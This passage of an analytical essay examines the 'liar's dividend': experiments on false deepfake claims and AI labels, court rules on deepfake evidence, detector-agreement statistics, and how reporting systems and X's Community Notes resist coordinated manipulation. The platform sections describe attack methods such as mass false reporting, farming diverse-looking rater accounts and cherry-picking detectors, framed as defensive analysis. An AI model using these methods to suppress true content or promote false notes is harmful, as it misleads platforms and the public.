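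On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, Phelan scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01. The reply explained 22% of the variation in ratings left after allowing for the other factors in the design (partial eta squared = 0.22). That corresponds to a gap of about one standard deviation, ten times the claim's advantage over an apology in Schiff and colleagues' Study 3, although that study measured support rather than leadership.

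The missing comparison is silence. If *D*, *S* and *A* are a politician's ratings after a deepfake claim, silence and an apology, then

$$D - A = (D - S) + (S - A)$$

Grohmann and colleagues measured only the gap between the ratings after lying and after apologizing, not the rating after silence. If silence would have earned a 3, lying raised the rating by nearly the whole gap. If silence would have earned a 4.2, lying gained almost nothing, and nearly the whole gap comes from the apology lowering the rating. The apology probably lowered it somewhat, because admitting to being drunk at work confirms something that bears directly on leadership.

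The result is still discouraging for a politician choosing between a confession and a lie. Grohmann and colleagues chose the apology as the comparison because, before deepfakes, denying video evidence was hardly an option. But a politician can also say nothing or give an innocent reason for slurred speech, such as medication, and the experiment doesn't show whether claiming the video is a deepfake works better than either.

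The deepfake claim did make people more inclined to think the clips were manipulated. On a scale from 1 ("not technically manipulated") to 7 ("technically manipulated"), with 4 meaning "undecided", it raised the average rating from 4.09 to 5.21 for Phelan and from 3.32 to 4.12 for Comey. The claim therefore left people undecided about Comey's clip on average. People were also undecided about Phelan's clip after reading his apology, which suggests that the definition of deepfakes shown before this question may have made them suspicious.

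Greater belief that the clip was fake explained about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points). This calculation is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the beliefs. People who liked a politician's reply may have decided afterwards that the clip was fake. A single question may also have measured belief too crudely to capture its full effect.

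After the researchers excluded careless respondents, only 182 people remained, 63% of them students. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it may be smaller among other people. The participants also didn't know the politicians and couldn't vote for them. Grohmann and colleagues think the video results in the American experiments may have been weak because half the clips were somewhat familiar, and people tend to find repeated information more believable. Someone watching the bystander's video usually won't know the officers either, so in that respect the German participants may be a better guide.

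The two sets of video experiments are compatible because Schiff and colleagues compared false claims about video with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared them with an apology. A larger experiment that used the same clips with silence, a plain denial, a deepfake claim and an apology would show how much of the difference in results comes from the choice of comparison. Grohmann and colleagues did not find that false claims reduced general trust in the media. Schiff and colleagues found a reduction only when they compared false claims with an apology, which may itself have raised trust by confirming the story.

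### False labels and fact-checks on real material

Viewers know that an accused politician may have a reason to lie, but a label or fact-check looks neutral. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed people an authentic video of a political speech about the EU's Green Deal, followed by a false fact-check that called it either misinformation or a deepfake. Some participants saw the fact-check immediately and others three days later. In total, 788 people completed both rounds.

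The false fact-checks made the speech less credible, even when they came three days later, and the effect of an early one lasted for three days. These results partly address a limit of the American experiments, in which the scandal and the reply came at almost the same time. The fact-checks didn't change participants' views on climate policy. Participants found the deepfake accusation less credible than the milder claim of misinformation, so an attacker might do better by questioning a clip's accuracy than by calling it AI-generated.

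*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found, in a representative sample of 3,861 British adults, that an AI label made a news article seem less accurate but did not reduce support for the policy it discussed. That loss of credibility alone could harm the bystander, because a person can decide that this beating never happened without changing their opinion of police violence in general.

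Other studies help explain why a false AI label can make people doubt an accurate claim. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated* describes two experiments in which nearly 2,000 participants doubted human-written headlines falsely labelled as AI-generated as much as headlines actually written by AI. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants, found that correct labels on AI-generated images also lowered belief in the claims beside them, including true ones. People seem to treat an AI label as a reason to think the claim itself is false.

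The most direct test of false labels on real photographs found no significant effect, but it was weak. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, had 1,354 people in the United States and the EU judge 24 social media posts. Half the posts had real photographs and half had AI-generated images, and half the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels, another saw correct ones, and a third saw some wrong ones.

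In the group with wrong labels, only two of the six posts that paired a real photograph with a true claim carried a false "AI-Generated" label. The analysis compared average belief across all six posts with the average in the group that saw correct labels, so a nine-percentage-point drop in belief in the two mislabeled posts would have lowered the average by only three points. Correct labels also had small effects. Participants rejected false claims beside AI images 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one.

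Participants could hardly tell when the labels were wrong. Just under 53% of those who saw wrong labels thought that some human-made images had been mislabelled, compared with 49% of those who saw only correct labels.

Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces with correct labels, wrong labels or no label. A brain signal that researchers associate with re-evaluation was larger with wrong labels than with no label. The participants may have noticed that the face and label conflicted, but the signal doesn't show which they trusted. For this test the researchers chose AI faces that people recognised as synthetic, which probably made conflicts easier to notice.

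Mitrevska and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which researchers labeled real photographs as either authentic or AI-generated. People had a much weaker emotional response to smiling faces they believed were AI-generated, but their response to angry faces stayed the same. A false label may therefore weaken some reactions to genuine pictures without affecting others.

### Doubt before anyone denies anything

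Many people suspect genuine pictures without any prompting. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues gave 2,870 British adults an article about protests in California (*AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, 2025). When the article carried a genuine news agency photograph without a credit, 47.2% of readers said the picture was AI-generated, compared with 45.8% when it carried an unlabelled AI-generated copy of the scene. Crediting the photographer and the agency lowered the figure for the real photograph only to 42.9%.

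The question offered only "yes" and "no", so these figures probably include many people who were guessing. Readers who thought the genuine photograph was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter. That belief may not have caused the difference, because people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its pictures.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues review two studies in which general warnings about deepfakes made people more sceptical of the videos they saw, whether real or fake. They also cite an analysis of 67 papers which found that people were more likely to doubt trustworthy news than to believe false news.

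A detector that finds nothing wrong with a clip should reduce this doubt. A formula in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* shows by how much, for a viewer who weighs the evidence rationally. Let *p* be the share of such clips that the viewer believes to be fake, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. If no clips carry content credentials, the probability that a clip is genuine after the detector passes it is

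$$\Pr(\text{genuine}\mid\text{passed}) = \frac{(1-f)(1-p)}{(1-f)(1-p)+(1-s)\,p}$$

If a detector catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips, a viewer who believes that 300 of every 1,000 clips are fake expects it to pass 630 genuine clips and 90 fakes. She would then put the chance that a clip it passes is fake at 12.5%. If she believes that 600 are fake, she expects it to pass 360 genuine clips and 180 fakes, and she would put the chance at 33% for the same clip and detector.

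This calculation uses the share of fakes the viewer believes in, not the actual share. A politician who says that nobody can trust recordings any more is trying to raise *p*, and an honest but alarming awareness campaign can raise it too. A better detector reduces the viewer's doubt. If it caught 95% of fakes, the doubt at *p* = 0.6 would be about 8%.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls the remaining doubt the liar's dividend. This is a little misleading, because the viewer has this doubt before the politician denies anything. The liar's gain is the additional doubt that the denial creates, which depends on how often people in genuine clips and people in fakes deny them. Suppose everyone shown in the 630 genuine clips and 90 fakes above denies the clip. A denial then doesn't change the viewer's doubt, which stays at 12.5%. False denials are more believable when fewer people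 make them. If everyone in a fake denies it but only half the people in genuine clips do, 90 of the 405 denied clips are fake, and her doubt rises to 22%.

The formula leaves out partisan loyalty, which the rallying claim tries to exploit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes evidence that most voters don't update their beliefs according to the formula, and suggests that fakes may do harm mainly by giving people permission to disbelieve what they don't want to accept.

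### Whether the dividend can shrink

Goldstein and Lohn argued in a January 2024 essay for the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, that the liar's dividend could shrink. A politician deciding whether to lie has to consider how many people will believe the lie and what happens if someone exposes it. Stronger norms against such lies, wider use of provenance and better public judgement could therefore make lying less attractive.

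Their argument about norms depends on liars being penalized. If a norm merely makes false denials rarer, the remaining ones become more believable, as in the example above. In Study 2 by Schiff and colleagues, a statement rejecting the politician's claim removed the support gained from the uncertainty reply, leaving support about where silence would have left it. This suggests that an exposed liar does no worse than someone who says nothing, and still gains if the correction reaches only half the audience.

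The gain in that study was only 0.08 standard deviations, so the fact-check had little to remove. A serving politician whom journalists confront repeatedly might suffer more than a former one in a single survey. But someone would have to show that, since the existing experiments provide better evidence that fact-checks remove the gain than that they impose a penalty.

Goldstein and Lohn want public education to make people better at telling true from false, but they suspect that much of the talk about deepfakes only makes people more sceptical. The warning studies support their suspicion. Labels didn't help either in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, where people who saw them were slightly worse at separating true claims from false ones than people who saw none. Goldstein and Lohn propose explaining how the liar's dividend works and preparing the public for false denials before they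 happen. Both ideas seem better than general alarm about deepfakes, but none of these experiments tested them.

Provenance would probably help large news organisations first, since camera makers have mostly offered them signing before anyone else. A politician filmed at a rally by three broadcasters might therefore find it harder to lie about the footage, while the officers in the bystander's video could deny it much as before.

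Goldstein and Lohn point out that having a friendly account make the denial lowers the risk to the person it protects. They suspect that people may most readily believe messengers who appear objective, and call for research on this. The false fact-checks that Hameleers and Marquart used appeared objective, and they made a real speech less credible without the speaker's opponents having to say anything.

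## Claims of AI fabrication in court

Courts can check whether a recording is genuine more thoroughly than voters or newspaper readers can. They can question the person who made the recording, order a party to hand over the original file, and punish witnesses who lie. False claims of fabrication should therefore work less well in a courtroom than in a news feed, and judges have mostly rejected those made without evidence. But even a failed claim can force the other side to spend time and money answering it, and a February 2026 ruling by New York's highest court has made such claims harder to answer in that state.

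### How a recording reaches a jury

In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires whoever offers a recording to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what they say it is. The standard is low, since the judge only has to find that a reasonable jury could believe the recording is genuine, even if the judge isn't convinced. Testimony from someone who knows the facts can be enough, so the bystander could testify that she filmed the officers and that the video shows what she saw.

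Jurors then decide how much weight to give the video. The officers' lawyer can cross-examine her, call an expert or point to gaps in the file's history. Judges in Canada have similar guidance, which the Canadian Judicial Council updated in October 2026 (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). It tells judges to notice when a witness can say only that someone else sent her the video, which may reduce its weight (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*).

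The same doubt about a video matters more in a criminal trial than in a civil one. Suppose the bystander's video is the only evidence of the beating, and a claim of fabrication leaves jurors 90% sure that it is genuine. If the beaten man sues for damages, he should still win, because he only has to show that his account is more likely true than not. If prosecutors charge the officers, jurors with the same doubt should probably acquit.

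### What an unsupported claim can gain

A party can call a video a deepfake for free, but rebutting the claim may require the original device, platform records and an expert. Suppose a man sues for $40,000 over a beating, and a genuine video of it raises his chance of winning from 30% to 70%. The video adds $16,000 to the amount he can expect to win. If he has to pay an expert $20,000 to defend it, he is financially better off dropping it.

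The Nevada case *DeMissie v. Ford* shows that even a weak claim of fabrication can take a lot of work to rebut. The plaintiff, who had sued a casino after a fight with its security staff, said that police and casino footage contained "deepfake insertions" of words he had never spoken, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance video. The police submitted a sworn statement from a systems administrator, the casino submitted a forensic analyst's report, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim. A casino can afford this kind of response more easily than a bystander whose video is challenged. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, published a memo on this and similar cases by its reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra.

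In several of the recent cases, the person claiming fabrication was facing the police or prosecutors. Hany Farid, the forensics expert who examined the White House video, told Axios (*Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence*, 2025) that lawyers could falsely claim that genuine body-camera footage had been tampered with, and that this might persuade people in places that distrust the police. An Ontario court rejected such a claim in *R. v. Medow* (2025) because nothing supported it.

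Powerful defendants can also argue that recordings may be fabricated. After Walter Huang died in a 2018 crash while using Tesla's Autopilot, his family sued the company and wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements on the system's safety. Tesla objected that Musk couldn't remember the details and that, as a famous person, he was often the subject of deepfakes. In April 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker called the deepfake argument deeply troubling, because it would let famous people disown anything they had said in public. She provisionally ordered Musk to testify for up to three hours about whether he had made the statements. Tesla settled the case in 2024.

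Questioning Musk under oath was an easy way to test Tesla's argument. Tesla's lawyers had only raised the possibility of a fake, but Musk would have risked perjury if he falsely denied his own words. A politician who falsely calls a recording fake at a press conference does not risk perjury.

### Rulings with and without evidence of fabrication

In *State v. Amyda* (2026), a sexual abuse prosecution, the defendant said that a video of the abuse might be a deepfake but pointed to no evidence. The Iowa Court of Appeals upheld the decision to admit the video. However, it treated the possibility of a fake as relevant to how much weight the video deserved, and the defendant had still been able to tell the jury that the video was fake.

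In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), in California, the defendant said that wiretap recordings were altered or AI-generated and asked to inspect the original recording equipment. The judge refused, partly because the defendant could still make his argument to the jury. Capra thinks this reasoning is wrong because judges should keep unsupported claims from jurors. The refusal also hurts the defendant if the recordings were altered, because he needed the equipment to find out.

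New York's Court of Appeals went furthest in accepting doubts about authenticity. In *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case, it ruled 4–3 that nobody had properly authenticated videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The majority noted that someone who had held the videos was technically skilled. It also found that real furniture in the picture wasn't enough to authenticate them, because fabricated videos often start from footage of real places.

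The majority was right about the furniture, but technical skill is a weak reason to suspect a fake now that almost anyone can make one. In dissent, Judge Madeline Singas asked what expert testimony the court would require whenever someone "cries 'deepfake'" without evidence. On Singas's reading of the ruling, the bystander might need an expert even if nobody had found anything wrong with her video.

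Judges have ways to stop lawyers from spreading general distrust of evidence. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) cites two cases. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily people can fake text messages, because nothing connected it to the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told jurors without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The court penalised this by overturning the judgment the defence had won, but only after a whole trial.

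Some suspicions of fabrication are justified. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), a California judge found that two of the plaintiffs' exhibits were deepfakes and dismissed their case. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a person in Texas whom prosecutors charged on the basis of audiovisual material that an informant had fabricated. Nobody has established that the informant used AI. The case ended on the government's own motion, without a ruling on whether the material was authentic. A defendant in that position may know that a recording is false but have no evidence to prove it.

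### Two steps before a recording has to prove itself

The committee has been considering deepfakes since 2023. Its draft of a new Rule 901(c) would make the challenger present their case first. A rival proposal by Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor, would do the same but differs in what the other side must then show. *The End of Reality* (2025), by NAPCO, an association of court leaders, sets out the rival wording.

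| | What the challenger must show | What the party offering the recording must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901 now | Nothing | A reasonable jury could find it authentic |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | A reasonable person could find that generative AI fabricated some or all of it | It is more likely than not authentic |
| Grimm and Grossman | A jury reasonably could find that AI altered or fabricated some or all of it | Its value as evidence outweighs its prejudicial effect on the challenger |

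The draft rule would mainly affect recordings whose authenticity reasonable people could disagree about. It would change little for unsupported claims of fabrication, which judges can already ignore. If a judge thinks a disputed video is 45% likely to be genuine, a jury can still see it under the current rule, but the draft would exclude it. The higher standard would keep out more fakes, but also some genuine videos whose original files have been lost.

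A dishonest challenger could also fake the evidence for the first step. A forged watermark or a false platform label might persuade a judge that a reasonable person could find fabrication, and the bystander would then have to meet the higher standard. The committee warns in its draft note that testimony from a witness with knowledge of the recording will ordinarily not be enough at that point, because a good fake can fool the witness. That reasoning makes sense for someone who merely recognises a voice, but less sense for the person who filmed the scene, who could lie about filming it but could hardly be mistaken.

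### The argument over whether to change the rules

The best argument for the draft is that the current standard is too low once someone has produced actual evidence that an item is fake. Capra's example is *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a dispute over a recorded phone call that the defendant called a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness knew the defendant's voice, but voice clones can fool people who know the speaker. Delfino (2025), a law professor who has submitted her own version of Rule 901(c), argues that witnesses and metadata may not be enough to reveal AI manipulation. A written rule would also give judges a clear reason to dismiss a bare accusation, and the New York ruling suggests that some judges need one.

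Starling Lab (2026) reports that Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, stands by her 2020 argument that courts already have sufficient tools. The Iowa court in *Amyda* reached the result that the draft would require without having the draft, which supports her argument. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that most federal judges surveyed by the Federal Judicial Center said they would reject an unsupported deepfake objection.

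The same survey suggests that the problem is still rare. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges had faced a deepfake challenge. That is better evidence about false denials than about successful fakes, because a denial has to be raised in court, while a successful fake goes unnoticed. But the survey covered only federal judges, and the Iowa, New York and *Mendones* cases were all in state courts. It also can't count people who dropped a genuine recording because they couldn't afford to defend it.

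In May 2026 the committee decided that an amendment on deepfakes wasn't warranted for now, but it kept the draft ready because changing the rules takes years. It also held back Rule 707, a separate proposal that would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to openly AI-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The rule could matter to the bystander too, since the officers' lawyer might otherwise present a detector's score without anyone who could explain its error rate.

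The committee then scheduled a symposium for October to ask whether either rule was necessary. OpenAI and Meta warned that month that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to establish what is genuine. But Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee, by contrast, was drafting rules that cover deepfakes, and expected the text in November.

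### Synthetic doubt at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, often using videos from places that investigators can't reach. In *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, Dashti (2026) uses the term "synthetic doubt" for a challenge to digital evidence on the ground that it may be AI-generated or otherwise manipulated. The term covers both honest and dishonest challenges, because judges rarely know at the outset which they face. His examples include a commander who says somebody cloned his voice in a video of an unlawful order, and a state that calls footage of mistreated detainees fabricated. No ICC chamber has yet ruled on a fully developed objection of this kind.

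Dashti proposes a three-stage test:

1. The party offering the recording explains where it came from and how people collected and preserved it, in as much detail as its importance warrants.
2. The challenger gives a concrete reason for doubt, such as inconsistent versions or a detector alert about a particular part of the file. A screenshot of a detector's score is not enough.
3. The judges choose a proportionate response, such as ordering disclosure, hearing an expert or giving the recording less weight. They exclude it only in exceptional cases.

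Missing content credentials would normally count for nothing, which protects witnesses with ordinary phones.

The hardest objection to this test comes from Article 67 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, which protects the accused from any reversal of the burden of proof and any "onus of rebuttal". Dashti answers that a defendant would have to give a reason, not prove that the video is fake. A defendant whose reason was too weak could still dispute the video's weight, and prosecutors who challenged defence evidence would face the same test. He compares the requirement to the court's rule that defendants must give notice of an alibi. He concedes that requiring a defendant to hire an expert before the judges would consider the challenge could violate Article 67.

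His threshold is lower than the American draft's, which requires evidence, not just a reason. He would lower it further when the other side holds the original file, and he would have judges consider ordering disclosure before they call an objection too vague. Martinez would have had a better argument for inspecting the wiretap equipment under that approach.

Dashti also lists a missing original as a possible reason for doubt. If a commander's supporters used false reports to get the first upload of a video removed, his lawyer could later cite its absence. Judges would need to ask how the original disappeared before they held its absence against the video.

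### Agreement between imperfect detectors

Detectors could supply the concrete reason for doubt that these tests require, but the Canadian guidance says they aren't reliable enough to settle whether a recording is real. One way to use them more safely is to require several to agree. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, from July 2026, tested this for legal settings, where a false accusation can do more harm than a missed fake. It ran four detectors and its SynthID check on the same 400 images and counted how many of the five agreed.

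| Checks that had to agree | Real images wrongly flagged | AI images caught |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 28% | 98% |
| At least two | 2% | 91.5% |
| At least three | 0% | 69% |

Requiring a second opinion removed most of the false positives with little downside. But the commercial detector Hive did better on its own than requiring three checks to agree. It wrongly flagged none of the real images and caught 84% of the AI ones. The real images dated from 2004 to 2014, before phones routinely used AI to process pictures.

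Agreement between detectors is weaker evidence when they make the same mistakes. In a larger test, two free detectors wrongly flagged 16.8% and 5.5% of 2,000 real images. If their errors had been independent, they would both have flagged about 18 images (0.9%). In that test, 33 images were flagged by at least two of the three detectors, nearly twice as many.

A lawyer could also run many detectors and mention only the ones that agree with him. If *n* detectors each wrongly flag a share *f* of genuine clips, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two flag the bystander's video is

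$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n - nf(1-f)^{n-1}$$

If AI detectors wrongly flag genuine exhibits 10% of the time and their errors are independent, two detectors would both flag a given genuine exhibit 1% of the time. If a lawyer tried ten detectors, at least two would flag it 26% of the time. Courts that accept agreement between detectors as evidence should therefore make each side disclose every detector it ran, including those that did not flag the exhibit.

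## Reporting systems that are harder to game

To resist false reports, a platform has to work out how much information each report adds and provide a way to reverse its mistakes. If 400 people report a video because an organiser told them to, their reports add little more than one would, just as two AI detectors that make the same mistakes give a court little more evidence than one. Most platforms keep their methods secret. The best public evidence comes from simulations and from Community Notes, X's system for adding context to posts, for which X publishes the code and ratings.

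### One review for each post

The simplest defence is to treat all reports about one post as a single request for review, so that extra reports don't give reviewers extra chances to make a mistake.

If a platform adds all later reports to a closed case, a wrong decision to leave material up becomes harder to correct. For example, a moderator might leave up a video without noticing that it shows a woman's home address, and nobody would look again. The platform could reopen the case whenever a report contains a fact that the moderator didn't have. Attackers can invent facts, but a moderator can check a specific claim against the video.

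The platform could also treat a burst of reports against an account as one case, with at most one strike, to protect accounts whose enemies report a different clip each time. In the earlier example of 250 protest clips, reviewers would still wrongly remove five, but the account would stay up with the other 245. Some real offenders would also get only one strike, so moderators would need a way to override the limit.

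### What a report is worth

A platform can also give more weight to more reliable reporters. The usual measure of reliability is the likelihood ratio, the chance that a person reports a post that breaks the rules divided by the chance that they report one that doesn't. Someone who reports 30% of the violations they see and 5% of the permitted posts has a ratio of 6. Someone who reports both equally often has a ratio of 1, so their reports give no information about whether a post breaks the rules.

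Each independent report multiplies the odds of a violation by the reporter's ratio. If *O*<sub>0</sub> is the odds before anyone reports and *λ*<sub>1</sub> to *λ<sub>n</sub>* are the ratios, then

$$O = O_0 \times \lambda_1 \times \lambda_2 \times \cdots \times \lambda_n, \qquad \Pr(\text{violation}) = \frac{O}{1+O}$$

Suppose 5% of posts of a certain kind break a rule, or odds of 1 to 19. Three reliable reporters with a likelihood ratio of 6 each multiply the odds by 216, raising the probability to 92%. Now suppose 400 people in a coordinated campaign report the post, each with a barely informative ratio of 1.2. The resulting probability depends almost entirely on how many separate sources the platform counts them as.

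| Reports | Counted as | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable reporters, ratio 6 | 3 sources | 92% |
| 400 coordinated reporters, ratio 1.2 | 400 sources | Almost 100% |
| The same 400 | 17 sources | 54% |
| The same 400 | 1 source | 6% |

The third row is worrying because a platform could recognise nearly all of the coordination, mistake the 400 accounts for 17 independent people, and still conclude that the post probably breaks the rules.

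Honest reports aren't fully independent either, because people on the same side of a dispute tend to object to the same things. In the climate experiment by Enock and colleagues, participants were about nine times as likely to flag mild criticism of their own side as mild criticism of the other side. At those error rates, if both groups flag about half of the real abuse, a flag from the side under attack is about 11 times as likely on real abuse as on mild criticism, and a flag from the other side is about 100 times as likely. So a platform learns much more from a report by someone with no reason to take offence.

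### Learning who is reliable

Platforms don't know these ratios in advance. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called Detective that learns them even when some users lie. It was inspired by a tool that let Facebook users in Germany flag fake news.

Detective estimates how often each user flags fake stories and how often they leave genuine ones alone. It combines the flags much as in the formula above, and also counts people who saw a story and didn't flag it. It then multiplies the probability that a story is fake by the number of people who would still see it, and sends the highest-scoring stories to an expert. Only the expert's verdict can block a story. Each verdict also shows which users were right, which improves Detective's estimates of them.

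A system that always relies on its current best estimates can fail to learn how accurate some users are. If one user is known to be slightly better than a coin toss, while another could be always right or always wrong, the system may keep following the first and never learn which is true of the second. Detective therefore randomly draws a plausible accuracy for each user in every round, so the flags of little-known users sometimes decide what the expert sees.

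Tschiatschek and colleagues tested Detective in a simulation on a real network of 4,039 Facebook users. In each of 100 rounds, 25 new stories appeared, about a fifth of them fake, and the expert could check five. Detective did nearly as well as a hypothetical system that had the correct label for every story. It stayed effective when most users were liars, while a version that treated all users as equally reliable got worse as the share of liars grew.

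However, the liars in the simulation gave the wrong answer 90% of the time, so once Detective had identified them, a flag from one was good evidence that a story was genuine. A real attacker could instead report spam accurately for months and lie only about the bystander's video. The algorithm also assumes that users decide independently, so it has no defence against 400 accounts that act together.

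These weaknesses matter less if reports only determine what a moderator looks at first. Three patient liars, each with a ratio of 6, could push the bystander's video to 92%. A platform that automatically removes anything above 90% would take the video down, but if the score only moved it to the front of the queue, a moderator would see it sooner and probably leave it up. Keeping a separate record for each type of complaint would also make reputation harder to build, because accurate spam reports would not make a user's reports of violence more credible.

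### Spotting coordination

Platforms can look for near-identical complaints, bursts of reports, and accounts that keep reporting the same targets. Near-identical wording is becoming a weaker clue, since a language model can write 400 differently worded complaints in minutes. A pattern of joint activity is harder to hide, at least if the attackers reuse their accounts. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and X, notes that a group becomes easier to detect each time it attacks another target. A group that wants only one video removed may never leave such a pattern.

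Coordination also doesn't prove that a report is false. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023) cites research on Taylor Swift fans who reported sexual deepfakes of her on X because they felt responsible for protecting her. It also cites Chinese fans who publicly organised mass reports of posts criticising their favourite celebrities. The two campaigns could look much the same in a platform's logs. Counting a coordinated group as one source is therefore safer than discarding its reports. The deepfakes and the bystander's video would each still get one review, rather than 400.

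### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes approaches the problem differently, by looking for support that a single faction can't supply. Contributors write short notes about misleading posts and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X, a note becomes public if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful. Selvam and colleagues set out the core formula:

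$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here *r̂<sub>un</sub>* is the predicted rating of note *n* by user *u*, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful". *μ* is the average rating, and *i<sub>u</sub>* measures how generously the user usually rates notes. The terms *f<sub>u</sub>* and *f<sub>n</sub>* place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the software infers from past ratings without asking anyone about their politics. The note's helpfulness score, *i<sub>n</sub>*, is what remains after accounting for these terms. To be published, a note generally needs a score of at least 0.40 and an *f<sub>n</sub>* between −0.5 and 0.5.

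A note's ratings can be plotted against the raters' viewpoints, with a straight line fitted through the points. The line's slope is *f<sub>n</sub>*, and its height in the middle, after allowing for the raters' usual generosity, is *i<sub>n</sub>*. The line is flat and high if both sides like the note. If only one side likes it, the line is steep and fairly low in the middle, and more votes from that side mostly make it steeper.

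The software also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates the effect. If *k* people have rated a note, their ratings must exceed what their generosity and viewpoint would predict by an average of at least

$$0.40\left(1+\frac{8.97}{k}\right)$$

With 10 ratings this is 0.76, and with 50 it is 0.47. A handful of enthusiastic friends is rarely enough.

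Suppose someone adds a note to the bystander's video saying that AI made it. If 400 supporters of the police rate the note as helpful and everyone else rejects it, the note should stay hidden. But a true note under a politician's false claim that the video is AI-generated also needs support from both sides.

### How well the rule resists organised voting

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes. When about 20% of raters coordinated to vote down helpful notes with a particular viewpoint, none of the helpful notes they targeted were published, while other notes were unaffected. If raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% could be enough to block nearly all of the targeted notes.

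X removes raters who disagree too often with the final result. In these simulations, the filter stopped working once about 12% of raters were voting down helpful notes indiscriminately, because by then they had shifted the result X was judging them against.

A published note on X typically has only around 57 ratings, so someone who wants to suppress a single note probably needs far fewer accomplices than 5% of X's raters. X has more than one million raters, so 5% would be over 50,000 people.

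Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite attack, in which accounts first build voting histories that make them look politically diverse and then all support the same note. Fewer than ten extra ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% of recent notes with below-average scores past the threshold, but none of the notes that raters had already clearly rejected. They estimated the cost at about $30 per note, mostly for phone plans to verify the accounts.

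That estimate covers only the core formula. X also looks for groups that vote together, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. Because of this research, X added a check that uses ratings it requests from randomly chosen contributors. X doesn't show a note if its score among them differs too much from its overall score. An attacker can't choose who gets asked, so if X asks 1% of contributors, the attack needs about a hundred times as many accounts.

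Laprevotte's tests suggest that under X's current rule, suppressing a note is easier than promoting one. One established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts working together could promote only 4.0% of theirs. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its support is at least as strong as that of five notes X published earlier. This cuts suppression by one account to 5.6% but lets five accounts promote 17.7% of their targets. The better rule depends on whether a missing correction or a false one does more harm, and for the bystander, a false "AI" note under her own video is probably worse.

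Requiring agreement also makes the system slower and reduces its coverage. Of the 857,256 notes in Laprevotte's test period, X published about 11%. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. It also found that accurate notes often went unpublished when they concerned politically charged events, which are also where people film the police.

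Meta uses a similar system in the United States. According to its *Community Notes* page, Meta is beginning tests in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, but won't publish notes there until it is confident that the system works well. The Oversight Board has advised that the initial rollout exclude countries with repressive human rights records and weak civil societies, and wants evidence that Meta has tested the system against attackers.

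Platforms could require agreement between people on opposing sides before reports speed up a removal. The experiments by Enock and colleagues suggest that clear abuse would meet this requirement, since even people on the other side flagged about half of it. But the rule wouldn't help someone threatened in a small group where everyone who might report the threat is on the same side.

### Farmed reputations and discounted minorities

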